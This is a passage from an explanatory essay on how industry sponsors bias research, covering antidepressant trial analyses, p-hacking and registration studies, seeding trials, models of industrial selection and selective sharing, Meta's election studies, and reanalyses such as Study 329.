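Companies could produce this effect by designing trials in their drugs' favour or by publishing selectively. To test the first explanation, Oostrom estimated how well each drug should do given the trial's size, length and dose, and its patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate. Oostrom then checked whether these features were more favourable in sponsored trials. The seven features accounted for about 4% of the sponsorship effect.

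The 95% confidence interval runs from -38% to 45%, so the data are compatible with these features explaining nearly half of the effect, or with sponsors choosing features that worked against their own drugs. Oostrom also had no data on some features that could matter, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. The analysis compares trials of the same pair of drugs, which removes any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak comparison drug. Oostrom found separately that companies do test their drugs against weaker competitors and tend to fund trials of more effective drugs.

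The evidence for selective publication is stronger. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. When a drug's maker was involved, a result one standard deviation better made publication about 15 percentage points more likely. For other drugs, the increase was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

These 77 are only some of the unpublished trials. To estimate how many more there were, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in the data. This suggests researchers ran about four trials for every one with known results. How much of the sponsorship effect the missing trials explain depends on what one assumes about them.

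| Assumption | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| Each of the 77 unpublished trials counts once | 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four trials | About 50% |
| Every trial in the data stands for four, and the missing ones all resemble the 77 | About 90% |

The last assumption means counting each unpublished trial 19 times. It also applies a ratio from 2006 to 2010 to decades of trials, and some of the missing trials may have stopped early rather than produced unwelcome results. The range from 50% to 90% therefore reflects different assumptions, and each estimate has a large margin of error. Even so, the results suggest that Sterne was largely right about where the bias lies, at least for antidepressants. Much of it comes from unpublished trials, and no rating of the published ones could detect that part.

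### What changed after 2005

If missing trials cause much of the bias, the registration rule that leading journals introduced in 2005 should have reduced it. Oostrom estimates a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations for trials published through 2005 and about 0.07 for later ones, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. In a separate comparison, the effect was 0.19 for unregistered trials and close to zero for registered ones. That difference is less certain, partly because only 12% of the sample was registered.

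Oostrom's study is the best evidence that a procedure can make sponsored research more reliable and not just better reported. Oostrom measured the gap between sponsored results and other funders' results for the same drugs. The gap narrowed after journals introduced a rule aimed at what seems to be its main cause.

But a 2007 US law also required sponsors of many trials to report their results, and expectations about openness were rising generally at about the same time. Oostrom acknowledges that these influences are hard to separate. It is harder still because trials typically took four years to go from registration to publication, so many published soon after 2005 would have started before the rule applied.

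The drugs' age may also have contributed. In Oostrom's data, no pair of drugs that still lacked generic competitors had trials with different sponsors. The later comparisons may therefore rely heavily on older drugs, from which companies had less to gain. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect for drugs with higher sales and for those among the first of their kind.

It is also unclear how registration could have had such a large effect when more than three-quarters of the registered antidepressant trials from 2006 to 2010 still had no results in the data. Companies may have become less selective because outsiders could now notice a missing trial. If not, something besides registration must explain much of the improvement.

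Joel Lexchin, who co-wrote the Cochrane review and its earlier version, told the Canadian Medical Association Journal in 2013 that the previous decade's changes "haven't made any difference". Sponsored studies were still more often favourable. But the Cochrane comparison did not hold the drugs constant, so it could have missed an improvement like the one Oostrom found.

### P-values in registered trials

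Other economists have looked for signs of manipulation in the p-values that sponsors report to ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and a drug's approval can depend on reaching that threshold. If researchers try several analyses and keep the best one (p-hacking), or hide results that fall just short, a disproportionate number of reported p-values will be just below 0.05.

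In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2020), Adda, Decker and Ottaviani examined 12,621 p-values from 4,977 drug trials. They converted each p-value to a z-score with the formula z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A p-value of 0.05 becomes a z-score of 1.96, and smaller p-values give higher z-scores. They found no spike in z-scores just above 1.96, although earlier studies had found one in journal articles in several fields.

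They did find a suspicious rise in the share of significant results from industry-sponsored trials between phase II, which tests a drug on fairly small groups, and phase III, which tests it on larger ones before approval. The share rose from 45.7% to 70.6% in those trials but stayed at about 35% in others.

Companies might simply have dropped the drugs that did badly in phase II. To test this, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition and estimated how the early result affected a company's decision to continue. They then calculated how many significant results phase III should contain if companies had done nothing more than choose which drugs to continue.

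For the ten largest companies, this explained nearly all of the increase, leaving 3.4 percentage points that could be chance. For smaller companies, it explained less than a third, leaving 18.4 points. The number of phase III results from smaller companies also jumped at the significance threshold, which suggests they withheld some results that fell short. The researchers suggest that small firms have less reputation to lose.

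The large companies' trials therefore seem closer to the earlier example of a sound test of better drugs than to the example of a tilted test. But the method assumes that, apart from this selection, similar trials in the two phases should give similar results. It also cannot detect a trial that honestly reports a comparison with a poor alternative.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, used a later version of the registry to compare trials that sponsors had registered by their start date with trials registered afterwards. In the late-registered trials, the main results were an estimated 54% more concentrated just above the 5% significance threshold than just below it. The preregistered trials showed no clear jump at the threshold. Neither group showed a jump in less important outcomes, which a sponsor has less reason to manipulate.

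Careful researchers might both register on time and report honestly, in which case registration would indicate their integrity without causing it. To address this, Decker and Ottaviani looked at results very close to the significance threshold. Of these, 63% were significant in late-registered trials, and the share was 8.6 percentage points lower in preregistered trials. Among trials by the same sponsor, the gap was 10 to 12 points, though this estimate was less certain. Neither blinding nor an independent data-monitoring committee had a comparable effect. As the researchers expected, the gap shrank when they included results further from the threshold, because other differences between the trials then matter more.

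The sample leaves out most trials. Only 43.5% of eligible trials had reported any results to the registry, and only 9.5% had reported an exact p-value for a main outcome. These trials were also more likely to be preregistered than the ones without results. The test could not reveal what sponsors did with the unreported results.

Studies in other settings have found less benefit from registration. Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 working paper by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, who found no evidence that the journals' registration rule had reduced publication bias in medicine. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that registration alone did not reduce signs of p-hacking, but a complete analysis plan written in advance did. A registration that specifies an outcome but not the analysis leaves researchers free to try several analyses.

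### Whether anyone enforces the plan

ClinicalTrials.gov does not require a complete analysis plan, and sponsors can edit an entry at any time. The registry keeps every version but displays the latest first. US law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for failing to report results. According to Decker and Ottaviani, the FDA had issued only four formal notices of non-compliance by April 2023, and none had led to a fine.

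Timely registration has become common, reaching about 80% of the drug trials examined, and industry does not seem to lag behind. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* covers 473 trials that a Swiss ethics committee approved between 2016 and 2020. Sponsors registered 86.3% of the industry trials before the first patient enrolled, compared with 62.3% of the investigator-sponsored trials. A reader who treated timely registration as a sign of independence from industry would therefore often be wrong.

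Registration also does little to stop researchers switching outcomes if nobody compares the article with the original plan. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues made that comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed the CONSORT reporting checklist. Only nine trials had reported their outcomes correctly. Between them, the other 58 had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

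## How a sponsor can shape results without breaking a rule

Registries help readers catch switched outcomes and missing trials, but a sponsor can also influence research in ways that leave nothing to catch, and everything in the resulting paper may be true. The sponsor can test its product against a rival on favourable terms, pay for more work by honest scientists whose methods already suit it, or control the thing the researchers are measuring.

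### Rival drugs that each won

By the early 2000s, several companies were selling newer schizophrenia drugs and testing them against their competitors' drugs. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected these trials in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They took 30 abstracts from company-funded trials, replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", hid the doses, and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, the favoured drug was the sponsor's. Companies that had tested the same pair of drugs often reached opposite conclusions.

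The three claims in the title cannot all be true on the same measure. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone or quetiapine did, and risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine did.

The 27 out of 30 figure describes the abstracts' conclusions, not how much better the sponsors' drugs performed. The doctors' six-point scale had no neutral score. If an abstract presented the two drugs as about equal but called the sponsor's a success because of minor advantages, it counted in the sponsor's favour. This may be one reason Oostrom, who compared measured efficacy, found only a small and uncertain sponsorship effect for antipsychotics.

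Two of the researchers then read the full reports, knowing who had paid, and looked for choices that could have helped the sponsor.

| Choice | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A high dose of the rival drug | Competitors let patients take up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although studies had found 4 to 8 mg best. Its own maker used 2 to 6 mg. | More side effects with no added benefit |
| A low dose of the rival drug | Competitors capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, below its most effective dose of 20 mg | A weaker rival |
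| The speed of dose increases | Doctors have to raise risperidone's dose in steps, but not olanzapine's | An advantage for olanzapine in a short trial |
| The patients | Reports seldom said whether a trial excluded people whom the older drug had already failed to help | A harder test for the older drug |
| The standard for "no worse" | A drug could pass with just over 60% of its rival's effect | A pass for a weaker drug |
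| The outcome | Comparing weight gain with a drug already known to cause it | A predictable win |

A paper can report every one of these choices accurately. A psychiatrist who knows the usual doses can spot some of them. Heres and colleagues suggest that sponsors ask the rival company how to dose its drug. But a competitor that used a high dose of risperidone could sometimes defend that dose by pointing to risperidone's package insert.

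The researchers call their analysis speculative, because only repeating a trial without the suspect choice could show whether the choice mattered. Most of the choices were subtle, and the researchers saw no attempt to mislead. Oostrom's finding that trial design explained little of the sponsorship effect is another reason for caution, though that finding is uncertain. Readers could not easily rely on independent trials instead, because Heres and colleagues found only nine, some with as few as nine patients per group.

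As with bisphenol A, readers can ask which test a sponsor with the opposite interest would have chosen. For these drugs, they can look up the answer, because the rival companies ran their own trials. If the two companies used different doses of the same drug, the dose is the first thing to check.

### A trial that served the sales force

A trial can also serve a purpose that its report never mentions. In 1999 Merck began a trial called ADVANTAGE, which compared its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with naproxen in 5,557 people with osteoarthritis. This is the trial whose first author said Merck wrote the first draft of the article. According to the German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief, 5.9% of patients on rofecoxib stopped treatment over 12 weeks because of stomach or bowel problems, compared with 8.1% on naproxen.

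In a summary for family doctors, Shaughnessy pointed out that the trial compared a low dose of rofecoxib with a high dose of naproxen. Nobody knew whether a lower dose of naproxen would have done as well.

A seeding trial looks like research, but its main purpose is to get doctors to start prescribing a drug. *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) examines internal documents that Merck handed over in lawsuits. It concludes that Merck's marketing division designed the ADVANTAGE trial and handled its data, and that the company hid this from patients, doctors and ethics boards.

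*Bad seed?* (2008) quotes an award nomination for marketing staff, which said one aim of the trial was to "provide product trial among a key physician group to accelerate uptake". In another document, an employee wrote that the trial might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents". Merck used about 600 family doctors who were new to research and paid them for recruiting patients, ABC7 New York reported. It later tracked how often they prescribed Vioxx and a competing drug, according to NEJM Clinician.

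Merck denied that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial. Jonathan Edelman, who headed its scientific affairs, said that the company's medical staff had designed the study and that it answered an open question about how patients in ordinary practices would tolerate the drug. He said the award form praised employees for making use of the research, and that the employee who wrote about a seeding study had misunderstood the term. Merck also pointed out that Hill's team had worked for lawyers representing people who were suing the company.

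Edelman could be right about the open question even if the marketing division was behind the trial. Hill himself called the underlying science sound, though he thought Merck's VIGOR trial made this one unnecessary. *Marketing trials, marketing tricks* usefully distinguishes the marketing functions of a trial from the features a company designed to serve them. Recruiting hundreds of doctors to win them over is a function, and it need not make the result wrong. Choosing a high dose of naproxen could have changed the result, whatever the reason for the choice. Leaving the deaths out of the article is a separate and more serious fault.

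The one clue readers had to the trial's purpose was its use of 600 sites for 5,557 patients, or about nine per site. According to ABC7, most trials rely on fewer specialists who each recruit many more patients, but Edelman called ten per site fairly typical. The number of sites is therefore a reason to ask about a trial's purpose, but not enough to establish it.

### How funding can bias a field of honest researchers

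*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) returns to the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who first proposed that suppressing irregular beats might save lives, warned that the drugs could also make irregular beats worse. Lown's group judged drugs by whether patients survived, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the extra beats stopped, which could be measured in days or weeks instead of years.

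Drug companies sought out researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept the same views, published prolifically and chaired the companies' conference on how to evaluate the drugs. Researchers without industry money soon used the quicker method too. The companies could choose whose work to expand, so they did not have to change anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection.

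Suppose that 100 laboratories each publish one study of a product. Fifty use a method that favours the product 70% of the time, and fifty use one that favours it 30% of the time, so 35 + 15 = 50 of the studies are favourable. A sponsor then pays each laboratory in the first group for one extra study. Now 70 + 15 = 85 of the 150 studies are favourable, or 57%. The laboratories name the funder in every extra study, so a reader can discard those studies and get back to 50%.

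This stops working if hiring depends on how much researchers publish. The first group now publishes two-thirds of the studies. If two-thirds of the next generation of laboratories learn its method as a result, that generation's unsponsored studies will be favourable 57% of the time. If the sponsor keeps paying for an extra study from every laboratory that uses the method, the share of favourable results will keep growing.

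| Generation of laboratories | Use the favourable method | Unsponsored studies that are favourable | All studies that are favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Second | 67% | 57% | 62% |
| Third | 80% | 62% | 66% |
| Fourth | 89% | 66% | 68% |

Discarding the sponsored studies now removes only a small part of the tilt towards the sponsor's product. Whether the tilt does harm depends on which method is more accurate. The sponsor chose its method for the results, and accurate methods don't always favour the product. If the favourable method were also the more accurate one, the sponsor's money would have improved the field.

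Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which researchers also learn from one another. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients actually do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but each researcher's method shifts these rates slightly up or down. The researchers test whichever option they think better and update their beliefs from their own results and their colleagues'. From time to time one of them leaves and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The chance of copying researcher k is

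E_k / ΣE_n,

where E_k is the number of trials that researcher k runs in each round and ΣE_n is the total for everyone the newcomer could copy. The sponsor pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.

The more the sponsor spent, the less likely the researchers were to settle on the better option. Spending had no such effect if they all used the same method from the start. Adding a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made things worse, because the sponsor's money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive. The agency did much better when it ignored sponsored trials in deciding whom to fund.

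The simulated researchers don't respond to money, so the model shows that a field can become biased without anyone being corrupted, but not how often this happens. Even without a sponsor, differences in method led many simulated communities to the wrong answer. Unlike real researchers, the simulated ones never question one another's methods. In the heart drug case, industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that revealed the deaths.

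A reader who suspects industrial selection should therefore compare studies' methods as well as their funders. Counting sponsored and unsponsored studies of the heart drugs would have revealed little once both kinds measured extra heartbeats. The reader would have needed to look for studies that counted deaths.

### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also benefit from research it had no part in. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to the industry and questioned the others. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this selective sharing and model it in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

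In the model, scientists test a new treatment that works slightly more often than an old one, which succeeds half the time. Policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only genuine results that happen to make the new treatment look worse.

Small studies often produce such results by chance. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with 10 patients will show it succeeding in fewer than half of their patients. The share falls to about 13% with 100 patients and to below 0.1% with 1,000.

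Weatherall and colleagues describe the average change in a policymaker's belief as a tug of war:

B_(t+1) = Y_S × Y_P × B_t

In a model where a new treatment is in fact better, policymakers update their belief in it each round using evidence from scientists and a propagandist. The scientists' evidence raises that belief and the propagandist's lowers it, so a policymaker moves away from the truth when the propagandist's evidence has the stronger effect. In many simulations, policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong answer while the scientists agreed on the right one. Adding more scientists often made this worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number of them, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from.

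The propagandist could also run small studies and publish only the favourable ones, much as an AI developer could report the best of many tests. This is ordinary publication bias, and it also worked. But sharing other people's results was often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect. The funding statements on the shared studies would not help a reader, since they name who paid for the research, not who chose to share it.

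The policymakers in the model are unusually trusting because they never account for the propagandist choosing which studies they see. A doctor who gets a reprint from a sales representative can guess that less flattering studies exist. This is harder to guess when the chosen study reaches the doctor through a colleague or a newspaper. Journalists can also slow learning unintentionally. In another version of the model, a reporter who always paired one study from each side left policymakers further from the truth than one who picked two studies at random.

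### Studying a platform while its owner changes it

Researchers who distrust a drug company's trial can usually buy the drug and run their own. But social media researchers depend on the platforms for much of their data, and a company can change its platform while they are studying it.

In 2020 academics and Facebook, now Meta, began a set of studies on how the company's platforms affected people during the US presidential election. The project had many of the safeguards covered so far. The researchers preregistered their plans, and Meta's employees were named as co-authors. The academics took no money from the company. Their co-chair, Joshua Tucker, told the Bloomberg reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was crucial to their independence. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed the work from outside.

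The first four papers appeared in 2023. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* reports that in three of them, changes to Facebook's algorithms or other features did not significantly reduce users' political polarisation over about three months. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, wrote that the studies added to evidence that key features of its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that some of the academic authors disagreed with the company's reading. The results support a narrower claim than Clegg's, because a three-month change cannot undo, or even measure, the effects of years of use.

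Wagner, the observer, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that it should not be a model for later projects, because the academics had "independence by permission" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) report in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Meta had to approve every experimental design. The two academic leaders already had ties to the company, and they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier project with it.

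Meta defended the partnership in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), saying the outside researchers were fully independent and did not answer to the company. Several researchers and the observer also told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had given them virtually all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence the work. This is good evidence that Meta did not interfere with the analysis, but it doesn't show which experiments the researchers would have proposed if they had not needed the company's approval.

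According to Information for Practice's summary, one of the 2023 papers found that Facebook's algorithms were not major drivers of misinformation during the election. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had changed the feed during the study. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the company had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced the amount of it on the platform. They compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The researchers had not disclosed the measures and their effects when they published the work, so reviewers could not take them into account.

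Random assignment does not solve this problem. Suppose that 10 of every 100 posts in the normal feed are misleading, compared with 6 in an experimental feed. If temporary measures cut the normal feed's figure to 7 and leave the experimental feed's at 6, the measured difference will be 1 instead of 4. That result would be correct for those weeks but a poor guide to the normal feed. Meta had an obvious reason to limit harmful content around a tense election, and the effect on the result would be the same whether or not it had the research in mind.

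Preregistration could not prevent this, because the researchers' plan did not bind the company that ran the platform. A reader of such a study should ask whether the product was in its usual state and whether anyone outside the company could verify that.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to the standards of proof. In one of the election studies, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers had tested many outcomes, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.076, which they did not count as significant. Meta's researchers had used a looser threshold of 0.1 in a study of benefits to well-being.

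Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, and different teams worked on the two studies, so the contrast does not prove that anyone chose the stricter rule to hide a harm. But a reader who knows only that one effect was "significant" and the other was not will be misled. Heres and colleagues similarly found that one group of researchers corrected for multiple tests in some schizophrenia trials but not in a comparable one.

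### Industry ties in social media research

In a field where companies control access, industrial selection could have a large effect. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues looked for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted funding, employment and joint research as ties if they fell within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

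| Where a reader looks | Papers with industry ties |
|---|---|
| The competing interests statement | 13% |
| Anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public records of the authors' ties | 49% |
| Ties of authors, editors and reviewers combined | About 80% (estimate) |

If a reader discarded the 20% of papers with visible ties, more than a third of the rest would still have an author with ties. Among the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with ties. Those authors may have thought the ties irrelevant, but readers had no chance to decide.

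The definition of a tie is broad enough to include a joint paper with a Microsoft researcher, even if the later study is about Facebook. The 80% figure is the least certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named. But when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

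Industry support was also concentrated. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and nearly everyone with six or more papers in the sample had industry ties. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out researchers who were already prominent, and the two explanations can't be told apart from this data.

The topics also differed, with ties especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. Weatherall and colleagues describe an older example, in which the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer, because it drew attention to a cause other than smoking. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether the technology companies changed what researchers studied or backed those already studying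 users. Research on users' behaviour may also depend more on the companies' cooperation, which would create ties even if the companies were not trying to steer the field.

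## Arrangements that take control away from the sponsor

Most of the influence described so far depends on the sponsor controlling things such as the dose of a rival drug, the patients' records or the decision to publish. With disclosure, readers learn about that control but the sponsor keeps it. Several arrangements give part of it to someone else.

| Arrangement | What the sponsor gives up | What the sponsor still controls | Main cost |
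|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reanalyse the patients' records | The last word on what the data show | The question, the design and the conduct of the trial | Months of skilled work |
| An academic statistician analyses the trial | Sole control of the analysis | The question, the design and the conduct of the trial | A second analysis of every trial |
| A contract guarantees the researchers' right to publish | Its veto over their results | Everything before publication | Little money, but the researchers may lose the sponsor |
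| Several payers fund research through an independent institute | The choice of researchers and methods, and the decision to publish | Whether to keep paying | Permanent staff and committees |
| An opponent tests or challenges the result | Its position as the only source of evidence | Its own studies | A second study or a formal hearing |

### Reanalysing Study 329

Study 329, the trial that Steel and Reutlinger disagreed about, tested Paxil (paroxetine) in adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, paid for it. From 1994, doctors at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression. The doctors randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors reported that paroxetine was well tolerated and effective.

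In 2013 an international group of researchers started the RIAT initiative ("restoring invisible and abandoned trials"). They asked companies to publish missing trials and correct misleading ones, and encouraged outsiders to do it if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329 and said that the article reflected its authors' honest views. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) therefore reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, following the company's original protocol.

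The protocol named two main outcomes. One was the fall in each patient's score on the Hamilton scale, which rates depression from 0 to 52. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or to 8 or below.

| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
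| Patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, 2001 article | 5 of 93 | 3 of 95 | 1 of 87 |
| The same, company's internal report | 7 of 93 | 3 of 95 | 1 of 87 |
| The same, 2015 reanalysis | 11 of 93 | 4 of 95 | 2 of 87 |

Paroxetine improved scores on the Hamilton scale by 1.6 points more than the placebo, while the protocol had treated 4 points as a difference large enough to matter. Chance could explain the differences in both main outcomes. Le Noury and colleagues' results for these outcomes matched the company's internal report. The 2001 article had also stated that neither main outcome was statistically significant, but its claim that the drug worked was based on four other measures that were not in the protocol.

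Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) replied that the academic authors, not the company, had added these measures before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. They said specialists had come to doubt the Hamilton scale's value for young patients. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues answered in *Study 329* that two of the added measures came from the Hamilton scale, but none of the secondary measures the authors had dropped came from it. Neither GSK nor the authors had ever produced the plan that supposedly listed the new measures.

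The reanalysts counted 19 measures that the researchers had added to the original eight. If a drug did nothing and all 27 measures were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would significantly favour the drug. Measures of depression overlap, which lowers that chance but also makes a lucky result on one measure likely to appear on others. Four successes among 19 late additions are therefore weak support for calling a drug effective when it failed on both main outcomes.

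The dispute about harms was mostly about how adverse events were labelled. The company's staff had coded suidical thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", while the reanalysts used the original descriptions by the doctors who had seen the patients. The 2001 article had also counted headaches and dizziness together with psychiatric problems as "nervous system" events. It reported 115 such events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Without the headaches and dizziness, the figures are 61 and 15, a ratio of about four to one.

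Keller and his co-authors objected that the reanalysts had used a newer coding dictionary and had counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drugs. This may explain part of the rise from 7 to 11 cases, but not why the article reported 5 when the company's own report had 7. They also pointed out that the trial's numbers are too small to establish a higher risk of suicidal behaviour. But they cited an FDA analysis of all the trials of similar antidepressants in young people, which found about twice the risk on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Study 329 cannot establish the size of the risk, but its restored figures fit the wider evidence better than the published ones.

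The reanalysts also had interests. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and that lawyers in a case about Study 329 had paid Jureidini for his analysis. Keller and his co-authors called this bias and said the coding was not blind. The reanalysts maintained that it was, and they put their data online so that others could recode the events. GSK's critics therefore also gave up final control over how the data are interpreted, which is a better reason to take their results seriously than their declarations of interest.

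Checking the harms took far more work than checking the benefits. For the benefits, the reanalysts needed only the company's internal report and its data on individual patients. To look for unreported harms, they needed the forms doctors had filled in for each patient, about 77,000 pages. GSK let them see these one page at a time through a remote connection, and they could not print anything. They spent about a thousand hours on the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total, and at least 1,000 pages were missing. They found 23 adverse events that the company's listings had left out among the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms they checked.

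### Adding an academic statistician

Few trials will ever get this much attention after publication. In 2005 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) tried to have the data checked earlier by requiring an academic statistician to analyse the raw data of every industry-sponsored trial it published. Its editor, Catherine DeAngelis, told American Medical News (2010) that if anyone questioned the analysis, the journal could call the statistician's dean. The journal would not have that option with a company's employee, but the safeguard depends on the university being willing to investigate research that brings it money.

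Companies seem to have avoided the rule. *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) compared the three years before the rule with the three years after. JAMA published fewer industry-funded trials in the later period, while *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had no such rule, published more. It is unclear from the study whether companies submitted fewer trials to JAMA or the journal accepted fewer.

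JAMA dropped the requirement in 2013, and according to American Medical News (2013) no other major journal had adopted it. The new editor, Howard Bauchner, cited better reporting standards as one reason. In a news report reposted by uk4sure (2013), he also said that the extra analyses had generally not changed the results meaningfully over the previous two years.

Bauchner's experience is some evidence that company statisticians usually calculate correctly, but companies with something to hide could have sent their trials to other journals. It also doesn't show whether the independent statisticians were checking the right thing. In Study 329, an independent statistician who only repeated the company's calculations would have confirmed them. To catch the problem, the statistician would have needed the original protocol and the authority to object to departures from it.

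An academic post does not by itself provide that independence, since Study 329 had many academic authors. *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, asked which scandals had been the fault of an industry statistician and which an academic statistician would have prevented. It added that academics have their own biases and that regulators seldom scrutinise academic work as closely as company work.

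### Contracts that protect publication

Researchers who find an unwelcome result may not be free to publish it. In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with three rival products for Synthroid's maker. The contract barred publication without the company's written consent. Dong found the four products equivalent, and JAMA accepted her paper. She withdrew it in 1995 after the company threatened to sue and the university's lawyers warned that she might have to defend herself without the university's help. The paper appeared in 1997.

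Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols limited the researchers' right to publish, and none of the published articles mentioned these limits.

A contract that guarantees publication would have protected Dong's paper at almost no cost. Such a contract helps less in a large trial, where researchers at each hospital may have only their own patients' data. They may also keep quiet to win the next contract. The guarantee applies only once there is a result, so it would not have changed the choice of rat in the bisphenol A studies or the dose of naproxen in Merck's ADVANTAGE trial.

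### The Health Effects Institute

The sponsor controls the design unless somebody else commissions the research. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has commissioned research on air pollution since 1980. The EPA and the makers of cars and engines pay for its core work in roughly equal shares. The manufacturers would benefit from evidence that exhaust does little harm, while the EPA could more easily defend its pollution limits with evidence that exhaust does a lot.

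Sponsors can suggest topics, but a committee of scientists chooses the projects by open competition and oversees them. A second committee, which had no part in choosing the projects, reviews the finished reports. The institute publishes the reports with the second committee's commentary, whatever the findings. A manufacturer therefore cannot begin industrial selection by funding more work from researchers whose methods suit it.

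The institute's best-known test arose from a dispute over other people's research. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. A larger study using American Cancer Society data found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted cities. The EPA relied on both studies to propose limits on fine particles, and industry groups demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers had promised their participants confidentiality, so they asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

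The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the data. In 2000 the team reported differences of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the original ones. It also analysed the data in many other ways and found that the link with pollution was stronger among people with less education. Industry's suspicions had been reasonable enough to check, but the reanalysis supported the original studies.

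The institute has also published new findings that its industrial funders had no reason to want. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) cites three of the institute's large projects, in the United States, Canada and Europe. All three linked air pollution to higher death rates even at levels below the legal limits of the time.

Pooling money does not produce this independence when the sponsors all want the same answer and can bypass outside review. In 1988 three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which also used outside scientists to review proposals. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found in 1996 that company executives had approved some projects without that review, and that these projects were more likely than the reviewed ones to support the industry's position.

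Even when a good firewall keeps sponsors from controlling a research fund, they can still stop contributing to it. Italy partly remedies this in medicine by requiring drug companies to pay 5% of their spending on promotion to doctors into a public fund, part of which supports independent research. But both voluntary and compulsory funds can study only a small share of the products on sale, and their committees take time.

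### Giving the other side a hearing

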